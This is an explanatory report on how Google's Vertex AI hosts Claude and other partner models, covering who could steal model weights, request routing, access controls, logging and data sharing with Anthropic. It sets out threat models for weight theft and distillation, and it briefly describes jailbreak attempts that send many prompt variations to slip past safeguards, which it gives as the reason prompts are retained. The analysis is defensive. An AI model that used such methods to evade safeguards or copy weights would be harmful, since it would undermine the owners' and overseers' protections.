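# How Google Vertex AI hosts Claude and other partner models, and what protects their weights

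## Who is involved and what each party needs protected

Vertex AI is Google Cloud's platform for using AI models and building software on them. A company can rent a language model there for its own product without running the infrastructure itself. Some of the models are Google's, and others, such as Anthropic's Claude models, belong to other companies. Google serves these outside models from its own data centres, so its machines hold the models' weights, which are among the most valuable property of companies that compete with it.

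Vertex AI has been called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform since 22 April 2026. In *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*, Google Cloud executives Gerstenhaber and Bachman (2026) announced it as the next stage of Vertex AI, which Google would no longer develop as a standalone service. In Google's own sample code, a request to Claude still carries a version label beginning with "vertex".

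Vertex AI customers find and enable models in a catalogue called Model Garden, which has more than 200 models, according to Gerstenhaber and Bachman. Google Cloud's *Get started* guide sorts them into Google's own models, such as Gemini; open models, such as DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, which anyone can download; and partner models, which another company owns and offers through the platform. Google Cloud's documentation lists 26 partner models from four companies: 15 versions of Anthropic's Claude, five Grok models from xAI, four models from the French company Mistral, and two Jamba models from AI21 Labs. The Grok and Jamba models are still in preview. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models were coming to Model Garden too. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview*, three arrived in an invite-only test, and customers may not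 yet use them in production.

### Weights and the managed API

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with roughly random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, so the final values contain whatever the model has learned. The software that applies the weights to a user's words is ordinary by comparison, and competent engineers could rebuild it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can therefore run the model.

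Developing a model's weights is the expensive part. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for the research and development of future models in the first half of 2026. Serving its customers cost $2.4 billion in the same period. Someone who stole finished weights would have the model without paying for its research and development.

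An owner can change a stolen password, but once a thief has copied a model's weights to a machine outside the owner's reach, the owner cannot switch the copy off or make it expire. The owner may not even notice the theft, because the original stays in place. A court can order a known thief to delete the file, but it may never find copies the thief has passed on.

Anthropic also can't apply its safeguards to a stolen copy, because it bans abusive users, watches traffic for signs of misuse and retires old models through the servers that run its models. Whoever holds the weights can also train them further to weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A newer release makes the old model less worth stealing for profit, but the old model can still do the same harm as before.

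A model's owner can give customers the weights, as the makers of open models do, or keep the weights on a server and let customers send requests through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. In a managed API, a provider also looks after the servers. The customer's program sends a prompt to an address that Google runs and gets a response back. Google Cloud calls partner models "serverless", meaning that the customer has no infrastructure to set up or manage. The customer also has no machine to log in to and no model file to copy.

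Hosting Claude on Vertex AI keeps its weights away from customers by concentrating the risk at the host. Encryption can protect the weights in storage, but a chip must be able to decrypt them to compute a response. The weights therefore have to be loaded onto the machines that run the model, which for Claude on Vertex AI are in Google's data centres. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* page, inference (running a trained model) also takes place on Google Cloud in the version of the service that Anthropic operates itself.

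### Three parties and two assets

Every request involves three parties. Google hosts the model, the partner (Anthropic, for Claude) owns it, and the customer is the organisation that sends it prompts through a Google Cloud project, the container for the customer's resources and permissions. The things worth stealing are the customer's prompts and responses and the partner's weights.

Both assets are data on Google's machines, but they differ a good deal in what they need. Some protections probably guard both. For example, a server that won't start if its software has been tampered with is a safer place for any data on it.

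A customer's prompt may contain a patient's record or a company's unreleased source code. It is small, it changes with every request, and a service can in principle delete it after responding. If it leaks, the harm falls mostly on that customer and the people the prompt concerns. A model's weights are the same for every customer, and the machines that serve the model need them for as long as Google offers it, so deleting the weights after each request isn't an option. An encryption key that the customer controls makes sense for the customer's own records, but it would be an odd way to protect weights, which the customer doesn't own and should never be able to access. If the weights leak, the partner loses its investment. If the model is capable enough to help with a serious cyberattack or a weapon, the leak can also harm people outside the arrangement.

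Google states in its documentation of partner models that it does not share customers' prompts and responses with third parties, and that it processes Customer Data, the contract term for the data its commitments cover, only as the customer instructs. It makes no similar commitment about weights on that page. The omission proves little, because Google wrote the page for people who call the models, and they have no weights to protect. Any promise to the partner about weights would have to be somewhere else.

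### Who might take them

An outside attacker, such as a criminal group or a state intelligence service, starts with no legitimate access. The easy way to get prompts is often to steal a customer's login, which may let the attacker read whatever that account can read. The login does not expose the weights, because the customer never had them. To get the weights, the attacker has to reach the machines that serve the model, the storage those machines load it from, or Anthropic's own systems.

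More than one provider presumably holds copies of Claude's weights. Anthropic trains and deploys Claude on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, as The Next Web reported, and Amazon sells Claude through its own cloud. Even if Google's security were perfect, an attacker could try to steal the weights from another provider.

A single rogue Google employee is harder to guard against because they already work inside the company. An engineer who investigates faults may need some access to live systems, and could misuse it for money, under threat or on behalf of a foreign government. Google shares the customer's and the partner's interest in catching such an employee. It can require a second person to approve access, keep logs that the employee cannot edit, and design its systems so that few people can reach the data.

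If Google's management decided to copy a partner's weights, or a government ordered it to, the adversary would be the company itself, and the people who approve access, keep the logs and design the hardware would all work for it. A control that stops one employee may do very little here, because the company can usually change the controls it runs. Most of what restrains a host is legal or commercial, such as contracts, courts and the business it would lose. Hardware isolation that an outsider could verify might be a partial exception.

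A customer calling the model is entitled to its own prompts, which need protection from other customers of the same service. Every customer is also a possible thief of the weights, since it could look for a flaw that lets it break out of the API and onto the serving machine. It could also collect many responses and train its own model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and it approximates the model's behaviour without copying the weights. The defences against distillation are usage limits and monitoring for suspicious patterns of requests, which are separate from the measures that protect the weight files.

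One set of controls serves the customer, while the other has to keep the customer away from the partner's weights. A control can work exactly as Google describes and let the customer see everything that happens to its prompts, yet tell the partner nothing about what happens to its weights.

### Google's ties to Anthropic

Google is Anthropic's host, chip supplier, shareholder and competitor. Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would get access to up to one million TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and a further deal in April 2026 added five gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026). Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Just before its stock market listing in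 November 2026, Anthropic projected that Google would own 13.7% of the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, but the final share price had not yet been set. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) named Google among seven buyers in a $26.0 billion private placement but did not give Google's portion. The class of shares that Google bought generally carries no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Google also sells Gemini, which competes with Claude. Anthropic wrote in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

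Google owns about a seventh of Anthropic and is due more than $120 billion from it, so it would lose a lot if Claude's weights leaked, and probably more if it took them itself. But Google also builds a rival model and could learn something from Claude's weights. Anthropic, in turn, cannot easily do without cloud providers. EconoTimes reported that sales through their marketplaces, including Google's, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

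Anthropic's IPO made many of its contracts public, but apparently not the most relevant one here, a contract for hosting Claude on Vertex AI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits to the October filing and lists financing agreements with Google, Amazon and the chip company Broadcom, a chip lease, office leases and a credit agreement, but no such hosting contract. Large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out. Google may well have promised Anthropic a great deal about the weights in a hosting contract, but outsiders can't check this from the exhibits Rijo describes.

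Outsiders can, however, examine what Google tells the customers who call the models about how it checks its servers, how it limits its staff and what it promises to do with Customer Data. Google built these controls for the customer's data, so the question is whether they also protect the partner's weights, and against which of the four adversaries.

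## How a request reaches Claude and who runs the servers

Customers can use Claude on Google Cloud in two ways. In Google-managed Claude, Google operates the service and processes the customer's data. In Anthropic-managed Claude, Anthropic does both, on Google's infrastructure. The Google-managed service is older. Following a request through it shows where a customer's prompt and Anthropic's weights end up on the same machine.

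### From the access token to the answer

Before sending its first request, a customer has to enable the platform's API in a Google Cloud project and accept the terms of service for Claude, according to Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models*. The program that makes the calls also needs a suitable role in IAM, Google Cloud's system of roles and permissions.

The program then gets an access token from Google, a string that proves its identity for a limited time. A developer can print one with the command `gcloud auth print-access-token`. The customer doesn't need a key from Anthropic, because Google checks the caller's identity.

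Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* has a short example in Python, which sends the words "Hey Claude!" to Claude Opus 5.5 and limits the reply to 100 tokens. (These tokens are words or pieces of words, and have nothing to do with the access token.) The web request behind the example starts roughly like this, with placeholders for the project and the access token:

```
POST /v1/projects/MY_PROJECT_ID/locations/global/publishers/anthropic/models/claude-opus-5-5:rawPredict
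Host: aiplatform.googleapis.com
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json
```

The first line contains the customer's project, a location (here "global"), the model's publisher and the model's name. Google takes the model's name in the address instead of the body, where Anthropic's own API takes it, presumably so that Google's systems can check permissions and pick a destination without interpreting the prompt. The last word, `rawPredict`, is the command to run the model on the body as it is. The body follows these lines and is almost the same as for Anthropic's API, with a version label, the 100-token limit and the prompt. It can be up to 30 MB, and a customer who sends many images may reach that limit before the model's token limit.

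Google also sets the customer's rate limits and quotas, and its systems find a machine to run each request that falls within them. *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026) describes a serving layer that sends each request to a cluster of AI computers in one of Google's regions, which are geographic areas with their own data centres, such as us-central1 in Iowa. A request to the global endpoint can go to any region with free capacity, and the customer can't choose which. In the paper's example, us-central1 is short of capacity, so the traffic goes to europe-west1 in Belgium or to another region with room. Two identical requests sent a minute apart could therefore run on different continents.

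Google does not describe what happens inside the cluster, but language models all work in roughly the same way. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the chips combine them with the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete or reaches the limit. The chips keep intermediate results for the tokens they have already processed, so they don't have to start again each time. Customers can also have the service keep these results between requests that begin with the same long text, which is called prompt caching. Larbi and Nardini say this can reduce delay by up to 80% and cost by up to 90%.

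`rawPredict` and `streamRawPredict` both return only text to the customer. The first returns the whole reply at once, while the second sends it a few words at a time as the model produces it, using a standard web technique called server-sent events.

### Global, multi-region and regional endpoints

The location in the address determines which regions may run the request. Anthropic lists three types of endpoint:

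| Endpoint | Location in the address | Where the request may run | Price | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | `global` | Any region with free capacity | Standard | Includes models newer than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Multi-region | `us` or `eu` | Any region in the United States, or any in the European Union | 10% more | Includes models newer than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Regional | One region, such as `us-east5` | Only that region | 10% more | Sonnet 4.6 and earlier only |

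The extra 10% buys a customer control over where its data goes. A German hospital that has to keep patient records in the EU can use Opus 5.5 through the EU endpoint. A bank whose regulator requires a specific region can't use Opus 5.5 and has to use Sonnet 4.6 or an older model.

Some customers pay a fixed fee for reserved capacity, which Google calls provisioned throughput. Anthropic says this requires a regional endpoint. Together with the rule above, that seems to leave the newer models without reserved capacity. But Google Cloud advertises provisioned throughput on the same page as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and mentions no exception. Either Anthropic's page or Google's is out of date, or there is an arrangement that neither describes.

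Google gives no reason for restricting regional endpoints to older models. The most likely reason is that demand for a new model is high and hard to predict, and Google can meet it with fewer chips if it can move requests between regions.

### Where the weights have to be

Neither Google nor Anthropic publishes a list of the places that hold Claude's weights, but we can infer a rough minimum number from the endpoints, based on how language models run.

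The chips need the weights every time they produce a token. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A fast network link of 100 gigabits per second would take 80 seconds to move them. If a machine in Belgium had to fetch the weights from Iowa for each token, a 100-token reply would take more than two hours. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, but even if the machine fetched only a twentieth of them each time, the reply would take almost seven minutes. Customers get their replies in seconds, so the machine in Belgium must already have a copy of the weights in its own memory.

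Wherever Google runs Claude, it has a copy of the weights in a form the chips can compute with. Google needs a copy in Ohio to offer Sonnet 4.6 through the us-east5 regional endpoint, because requests to that endpoint may not leave the region. Larbi and Nardini describe the multi-region endpoints for newer models, one in the United States and one in the EU, as resilient to the outage of a whole region. A model offered through both therefore needs its weights in at least four regions, two in each area. A region that runs the model only during an outage could load the weights when needed, in which case its copy is in storage.

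The true number of copies is probably much higher. One set of chips can serve only a limited number of customers at once, so a busy region needs many sets, each with the weights in its memory. A machine that restarts also has to reload the weights from a stored copy.

Anthropic lists 21 models for the Google-managed service, while Google Cloud's own page on the Claude models lists 16. Not every region has every model. Anthropic marks four of the 21 as deprecated, meaning that they are due to be retired. Google sets the retirement dates for its own service, and they can differ from Anthropic's, so Google may keep serving a model, and holding its weights, after Anthropic has retired it from its own API. Three others are versions of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offers only with limited availability. Google would need the Mythos weights to serve even one customer.

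A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so their security depends mostly on the least secure place that holds one. More regions mean more buildings, machines and maintenance staff, but may not mean many more people with remote access, because Google presumably manages its regions with the same central systems. Hosting the weights in more regions probably matters more for government orders. Belgian courts and police can reach a copy in Belgium, while Google, as an American company, has to obey American authorities.

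### Google-managed and Anthropic-managed Claude

Google announced the general availability of Anthropic-managed Claude on 23 October 2026. Gerstenhaber's *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (2026) presents it as direct access to Anthropic's platform, alongside Google's existing "in-boundary" option. In practice, customers use Anthropic's own API and Google bills them. They subscribe through Google Cloud's marketplace and sign in with Google credentials, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026).

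| | Google-managed Claude | Anthropic-managed Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Google | Anthropic |
| Data processor | Google | Anthropic |
| Where inference runs | Google Cloud, in the regions the endpoint allows | Google Cloud |
| Features | Core functions such as prompt caching, tool use, citations and structured outputs; no Files API, code execution, web fetch, Agent Skills or Managed Agents | The full Claude Platform, with new models at launch |
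| Controls for the customer | IAM, logs, VPC Service Controls, customer-managed encryption keys, choice of data location | IAM, audit logs |
| Invoice | Google | Google |

A data processor is a company that handles data for a customer, under the customer's instructions. VPC Service Controls put a perimeter around a customer's projects that blocks API traffic from carrying data out. Customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK) are keys the customer controls and can revoke.

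The row on controls is the least certain. It draws partly on *谷歌云开放Anthropic托管Claude部署选项，企业可在模型发布首日使用最新版* (2026), an AI-written item on the Chinese finance site 金融界. The item mentions the perimeter and the keys only for Google-managed Claude, but the Anthropic-managed service may have them too. It also mentions data residency in the Asia-Pacific region, although Anthropic lists multi-region endpoints only for the United States and the EU. If both are right, a customer that must keep its data in Asia probably needs a regional endpoint and therefore an older model.

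The features differ because Anthropic adds new ones to its own platform first. Some gaps are smaller than they look. For example, Google-managed Claude doesn't support Anthropic's interface for large batches of requests, but Google has its own batch service, as Larbi and Nardini note.

Google's phrase "in-boundary" seems to mean within the set of systems that Google operates and covers with its own data commitments. The boundary can't be physical, because the computers are in Google's data centres in both cases. Even if a prompt to Anthropic-managed Claude never leaves the building, it leaves the boundary when Anthropic's software receives it.

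### Whose administrators can reach the machines

Larbi and Nardini write that, for Google-managed Claude, Google provides the computers, adds more when demand rises, spreads requests between them and moves traffic when something fails. Google's staff, or automated systems under their control, must therefore be able to install, restart and repair the software that loads the weights and serves Claude. So some people at Google could probably reach the weights if nothing else stopped them. Google has not published how many people could do this, or what stops them from reaching Claude's weights.

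It also isn't public whether Anthropic's staff can log in to these machines. Google's commitment not to share prompts and responses with third parties suggests that they can't, at least not routinely, because an administrator could read the prompts there. Anthropic may still write the serving software, since its engineers know best how to run the model efficiently. Google would then be running software that it didn't write and perhaps can't freely inspect, which would make it a little harder to copy the weights unnoticed.

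In Anthropic-managed Claude, Anthropic's engineers operate the serving software. Google owns the computers, maintains the buildings and network, and presumably controls the layer beneath the serving software. That layer includes the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. On an ordinary cloud server, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of everything running on it. Anthropic says only that inference runs on Google Cloud. It could be renting virtual machines, whole physical machines or Google's own AI chips, and Google's level of access would differ in each case.

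The Anthropic-managed service probably reduces the number of Google employees who have a normal reason to access a running copy of Claude. That would help against a single rogue employee, but much less against Google as a company, which still has the hardware.

It's also possible that the new service added few or no copies of the weights. Anthropic already had its large deal for Google's AI chips and may be sending the new customers' requests to computers it was running anyway. Google-managed Claude, by contrast, requires copies on machines that Google's staff administer.

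A customer worried about its prompts may well prefer Google-managed Claude, which has more controls and keeps the data with a company the customer already trusts. But the Anthropic-managed service looks safer for the weights, because Anthropic owns them and runs the software that handles them. Customers choose which service to use, and as long as some choose Google-managed Claude, Google needs copies of the weights to run it. Moving everyone else to the Anthropic-managed service doesn't make those copies safer.

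### The preview of OpenAI's models

Google's data centres already held OpenAI weights when the private preview of OpenAI's models opened on 21 October 2026. Earlier that year, StorageReview's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Expand AI Hypercomputer Platform at Next 2026* reported that OpenAI was running ChatGPT on Nvidia-based machines in Google Cloud. With the preview, Google's own customers can also call the models through Google's API.

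According to Digital Matters, Google runs the models on dedicated infrastructure behind isolated gateways, with VPC Service Controls and audit logs. "Dedicated" could mean that no other model shares the machines, which would protect the weights from flaws in other companies' software, or it could mean only that Google promises a certain capacity. Neither Google nor OpenAI has said who operates the serving software from day to day, so it is unclear which column of the table above this arrangement resembles. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google Cloud processes requests that developers send from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. This suggests that Google manages the service but doesn't confirm it.

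Google also announced two protections that were not yet ready. One is a zero-data-retention option, under which Google would not keep prompts and responses. The other is Confidential Compute, which uses hardware isolation and memory encryption and is meant to keep even the host's administrators out of a running workload. If it worked against Google's own staff, it would interest a model's owner more than any other protection in the announcement.

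Google appears to have intended Confidential Compute to protect customers' data. Pogorelec and Digital Matters both report it together with zero data retention, which can only concern customers' data, and neither mentions weights. OpenAI likewise writes about regulated industries that need control over who can access sensitive data. NVIDIA says the same kind of protection for Google's Gemini models keeps prompts and fine-tuning data (examples a customer uses to adapt a model) encrypted and hidden even from the infrastructure's operators.

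The Gemini case is also a good reason not to read too much into this. It concerns Google Distributed Cloud, which lets customers run Gemini on hardware in their own buildings. Google therefore has to worry about its weights on machines in someone else's building, much like Anthropic in Google's data centres. Google surely cares whether customers can copy Gemini, yet NVIDIA mentions only prompts and fine-tuning data. Companies seem to describe this technology as protecting customers' data even when it may also protect weights, perhaps because customers are the ones who read the announcements.

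There is also a technical reason to expect some overlap: the chips need the prompt and the weights at the same time, so isolation that hides the machine's memory from administrators should hide both. But it only keeps out people and programs outside the isolated environment. If Google chooses the software that runs inside, it could in principle install a version that copies the weights out. The protection is much stronger if OpenAI chooses the software and can check remotely that nothing else is running. The value of Confidential Compute for OpenAI's weights therefore depends heavily on who operates the serving software, which the two companies have not said.

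### What Google and Anthropic have not published

The public documents on both offerings omit several basic facts about how Google serves Claude, which limits what an outsider can conclude. The omission isn't suspicious in itself, since an attacker would also like to know these facts.

The most obvious gap is that Google doesn't state where the weights are stored when no chip is using them. It could keep a copy in every region that serves the model, or a few central copies that machines load from as needed. Having more copies makes restarts faster but also makes the weights harder to guard. Google also doesn't state whether Claude's weights have their own storage system or share one with other data.

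It is also unclear who holds the keys that decrypt the stored weights. If Google holds them, an employee with access to both the storage and the keys could read the weights. Anthropic could instead hold the keys and release them only to machines whose software has been verified. A stolen file would then be useless without Anthropic's cooperation, although the weights would still be readable in the memory of the machines that serve the model. A customer calling the API could not tell which arrangement was in use.

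Outsiders also don't know which chips serve Claude. Larbi and Nardini mention only "accelerators" and AI clusters. Google's data centres have both its own chips and Nvidia's, and Anthropic uses both kinds, so Google-managed Claude could run on either or both. Hardware isolation depends on the chip, so an outsider can't tell whether Google could run Claude under Confidential Computing, let alone whether it does.

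Neither company has described how new weights get from Anthropic to Google. Anthropic releases models often, and for each one somebody has to transfer the weights, convert them to suit the chips, test the result and distribute it to several regions. Every step can leave temporary copies behind and may require people to handle the weights outside the machines that serve customers. Anthropic does some of its work on Google's chips, so for some models the weights may already be in a Google data centre when training ends. To offer a model on its release day, Google also needs the weights beforehand, while the model is still secret. Google tells customers when it will stop serving a model, but neither company has said whether Google then deletes its copies of the weights, or how Anthropic would check.

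## Who may use Claude on Google Cloud and who sees their prompts

An administrator decides who may enable Claude in a customer's Google Cloud project. Several more controls then limit an employee's access to Google-managed Claude. The customer sets most of them, but the few that Google and Anthropic set matter more for protecting the weights.

### Permission to buy and permission to call

According to Google Cloud's guide to partner models, only users with the Consumer Procurement Entitlement Manager IAM role can enable them. The role concerns purchasing because enabling Claude means accepting a supplier's terms. According to Google Cloud's instructions for Claude Fable 5, a customer on Google's standard online terms answers questions about the company and its intended use, then accepts the terms of Anthropic and of Google's marketplace. Customers with a privately negotiated offer accept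 that offer instead, once per billing account. Anthropic also bars some resellers, and Google Cloud warns that customers who get their billing account through one of them can't enable Claude.

The role stops an employee from committing the company to a new supplier without approval, but it doesn't control who uses the model afterwards. Google rejects calls to the model from any person or program without the permission `aiplatform.endpoints.predict`, which comes with the Agent Platform User role. An administrator can grant this second role to one person, a group, everyone at an email domain or a service account, which is an identity for a program.

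The predict permission doesn't limit what people send, so an employee who has it can paste a confidential client list into a prompt. Someone who steals that employee's access token can also call Claude until the token expires.

### Restricting models and endpoints

By default, anyone who may use Vertex AI can use every model in Model Garden except those that must be enabled separately. An administrator can change this with an organisation policy, a rule that applies to a whole company, a folder of projects or one project. Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* describes the relevant policy, `vertexai.allowedModels`. Each entry names a model and an action, such as `publishers/anthropic/models/claude-opus-5-5:predict`. If a folder's policy bans a model and a project's policy allows it, the model stays banned unless the project is set to override the policies above it.

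A company can list the models it bans or the models it allows. If it lists only banned models, it also allows every model that Google adds later. A list of allowed models blocks new releases by default, so an administrator has to update it whenever Anthropic releases a version that employees want. A custom policy has to name each model, so it can't ban all outside models with one entry.

The policy also applies to everyone in the project. If an insurer wants its security team to use Fable 5.2 and its claims staff to use only Sonnet 5.5, the simplest solution is probably a separate project for each group.

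Google is stricter about two extra features of partner models, web search and structured outputs (replies in a fixed format that a program can read). For projects that belong to an organisation, both are off until an administrator allows them. This makes sense for web search, since a search query may include part of a prompt and send it to another service. The reason for restricting structured outputs is less obvious.

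Another policy, `constraints/gcp.restrictEndpointUsage`, blocks the global endpoint. Customers with rules about data location can use it to make employees use other endpoints. According to ERP Today's *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up*, regional endpoints keep prompts, replies and the model's intermediate state inside the geographic boundary.

### Perimeters, keys and logs

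IAM accepts valid credentials from anywhere unless the administrator adds conditions. A VPC Service Controls perimeter can restrict where calls come from, so it can block a thief who steals a service account's credentials and calls Claude from a laptop at home. But it doesn't check the content of calls that the rules allow, so it doesn't stop the employee with the client list.

Customer-managed encryption keys protect stored data. An ordinary call to Claude leaves little stored data that the customer controls, mainly a log if the customer chooses to keep one. Revoking the key makes that log unreadable, but it doesn't affect Google's abuse-monitoring logs, which Google doesn't encrypt with customers' keys. The key also can't hide a prompt from the machine that runs the model.

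By default, Google keeps no request log for the customer. An administrator can turn on logging for each model and project, and Google then writes prompts and replies to a table in BigQuery, its database service. The customer can log every request or only a sample. Anthropic recommends keeping at least the last 30 days of logs to help investigate misuse.

Customers can't easily follow this advice for newer models. Google Cloud says in its logging guide that the feature works for Claude only through regional endpoints, and Anthropic says those endpoints serve only Sonnet 4.6 and earlier. If both statements are up to date, a customer can't use Google's tool to log prompts to Opus 5.5 and has to record them with its own software. Even for older models, the log can be incomplete, because Google accepts requests of up to 30 MB but doesn't log a request and reply that together exceed 10 MB. A batch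 of scanned documents could therefore be missing.

Google offers two other kinds of log, neither of which blocks requests. One records the number of tokens, the delay and any errors for every Claude request, but not the text. The other, an audit log, can show who called the model. Google doesn't collect audit logs of model use until the customer switches them on, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. A company that hasn't done so may have no record of what a thief did with its account.

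### The Advanced AI Safety Addendum

For some of the most capable partner models, Google keeps its own log whether or not the customer does. Customers have to accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last revised on 30 July 2026, which changes their contract with Google. By accepting, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and replies outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, and this overrides any earlier choice the customer made. During that time, Google may review them with automated tools or, if necessary, have authorised staff read them, but only to check that the customer uses the model safely and within its contracts.

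Google Cloud's guide to abuse monitoring, in its version from late November, lists the models concerned:

- All versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.
- Claude Opus 4.7 and later and Claude Sonnet 5 and later, but only when a customer turns on a setting for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which appears to be for customers who do security work.
- All versions of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna.

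Google logs all prompts and replies for these models and promises not to train on them. It stores the logs in the region or multi-region the customer selected, except those for the OpenAI models, which it stores in the United States. Both Google and the models' owners run automated tools on the logs. The owners' use of such tools seems to be new, since in August Google Cloud mentioned only its own. At that time, its list of these models did not include any from OpenAI.

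Google monitors most of its own models less closely. It may log a prompt to an ordinary Gemini model only if an automated check finds something suspicious and the customer is on the standard online terms. Its closest equivalent to the addendum is the rule for a version of Gemini 4 Argon that permits more cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts to that version and its replies for up to 30 days too, but it keeps them inside the customer's environment. Google describes no abuse log of its own for Claude Haiku, or for Sonnet and Opus in ordinary use, which may be why Anthropic asks customers to keep one.

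A customer consents once per project, in Google's web console, before enabling the first of these models. The person consenting needs the `aiplatform.consents.update` permission and must confirm that they have the authority to bind their organisation. The Vertex AI administrator role includes this permission, and many companies presumably give that role to engineers who have no authority to sign contracts. To prevent unauthorised consent, Google suggests restricting the permission or blocking the models. Because the consent covers the whole project, a colleague who later enables another of these models there probably won't have to consent again.

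Some customers can avoid the log for OpenAI's models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the customer requests an exemption through its Google account team, and if OpenAI approves, Google stops writing the project's prompts and replies to disk. Google may still hold them in memory for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. An approved project no longer needs the addendum. A customer's existing approval for OpenAI's own API doesn't carry over.

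Anthropic allows no such exemption for the models it calls Covered Models, which in June 2026 were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review their prompts and the models' replies, even if it previously promised otherwise. Anthropic tells customers who need zero retention to keep using its earlier models.

### Which prompts go to Anthropic

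As mentioned earlier, Google promises in its guide to partner models that prompts and replies are "not shared with third-parties". But in its guide to abuse monitoring, Google requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share both with Anthropic. Google currently publishes both statements. The guide to partner models lists Fable 5 among the models it covers, so the two statements, read literally, contradict each other for that model.

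In practice, the sharing rule applies to Fable 5. Google instructs customers to switch on sharing for each location where they want to use the model. According to Google Cloud's technical reference, if sharing is off, Google rejects requests to any model that requires it. When sharing is on, Google sends the logged prompts and replies to Anthropic in real time, in what it calls a "tamper-proof" way, presumably so that a customer who misuses the model can't edit the evidence.

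Anthropic's contract is more carefully worded than Google's guide. It states that Anthropic's technology gives the company no access to customers' inputs or outputs on Vertex AI, subject to the clause on Covered Models. Google may also see no contradiction, since the customer turns on the sharing and Google can treat this as an instruction. But a customer who read only the guide to partner models would wrongly expect Anthropic to receive nothing when they use Fable 5.

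It is less clear whether Google requires sharing for Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Its sharing rule names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although its logging rule covers all versions of both. Anthropic has said it will extend its own policy to future models of similar capability that it designates. It would be odd to require sharing for Fable 5 but not its successors, so Google has probably not updated the sentence. A customer could check by turning sharing off and seeing whether Google rejects a harmless request to Fable 5.2.

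| Model | Google logs everything for up to 30 days | Sharing with the model's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku; Sonnet and Opus in ordinary use | No | No |
| Opus 4.7 and later, Sonnet 5 and later, in the Cyber Verification Program | Yes | Not stated, though the owner may run automated tools on the log |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Required |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Yes | Not stated, probably required |
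| OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | Yes, unless OpenAI approves zero retention | Not stated, though the owner may run automated tools on the log |

*Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives Anthropic's reasons. Some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Each variation may look harmless or fail, so a system that deletes every request after answering it could easily miss the attack.

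In the same document, Anthropic writes that for customers on Google's platform, "retained data stays in GCP" (Google Cloud Platform), which seems to conflict with Google's instructions. Anthropic may receive the data in storage it rents from Google, so the data never leaves Google's cloud. Or the statement may be out of date. Anthropic says the same about Amazon's cloud, but InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the only setting Amazon permits for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sends prompts and outputs to Anthropic. For earlier Claude models, Amazon kept this data within its own systems.

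Anthropic says its staff can't read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags possible harm. The reviewers can't alter the record of their access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic can therefore keep a flagged prompt for longer than the 30-day limit Google gives for its own log.

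Customers who use VPC Service Controls to keep data from leaving their projects have a further problem with Fable 5, because the perimeter blocks sharing with Anthropic by default. Customers can normally let specified data out by adding an egress rule themselves, but Google doesn't support such a rule here and tells them to file a support case. They therefore have to ask Google to open the perimeter or do without Fable 5.

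Google Cloud advertises "in-boundary data processing" for Google-managed Claude. That description fits Sonnet, Opus and Haiku in ordinary use much better than it fits Fable 5, whose prompts go to both Google and Anthropic. Google can send Anthropic the log without giving it access to the server, so this sharing doesn't mean that Anthropic's staff can log in to the machines that run Fable 5.

### Limited access to Mythos

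An administrator who holds every role and has accepted every contract may still be unable to call Claude Mythos. In June, Anthropic listed Mythos 5 as available only to approved partners, and it also marks versions 5.1 and 5.2 as limited. Google's list of the Claude models that customers can call doesn't include any version of Mythos. Neither company describes how Google enforces the limit. The simplest method would be a list of approved projects that Google's systems check before they run the model.

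Under the terms of its access programmes, Anthropic can suspend or end a customer's access. The Mythos limit therefore differs from an organisation policy, which the customer can change at any time.

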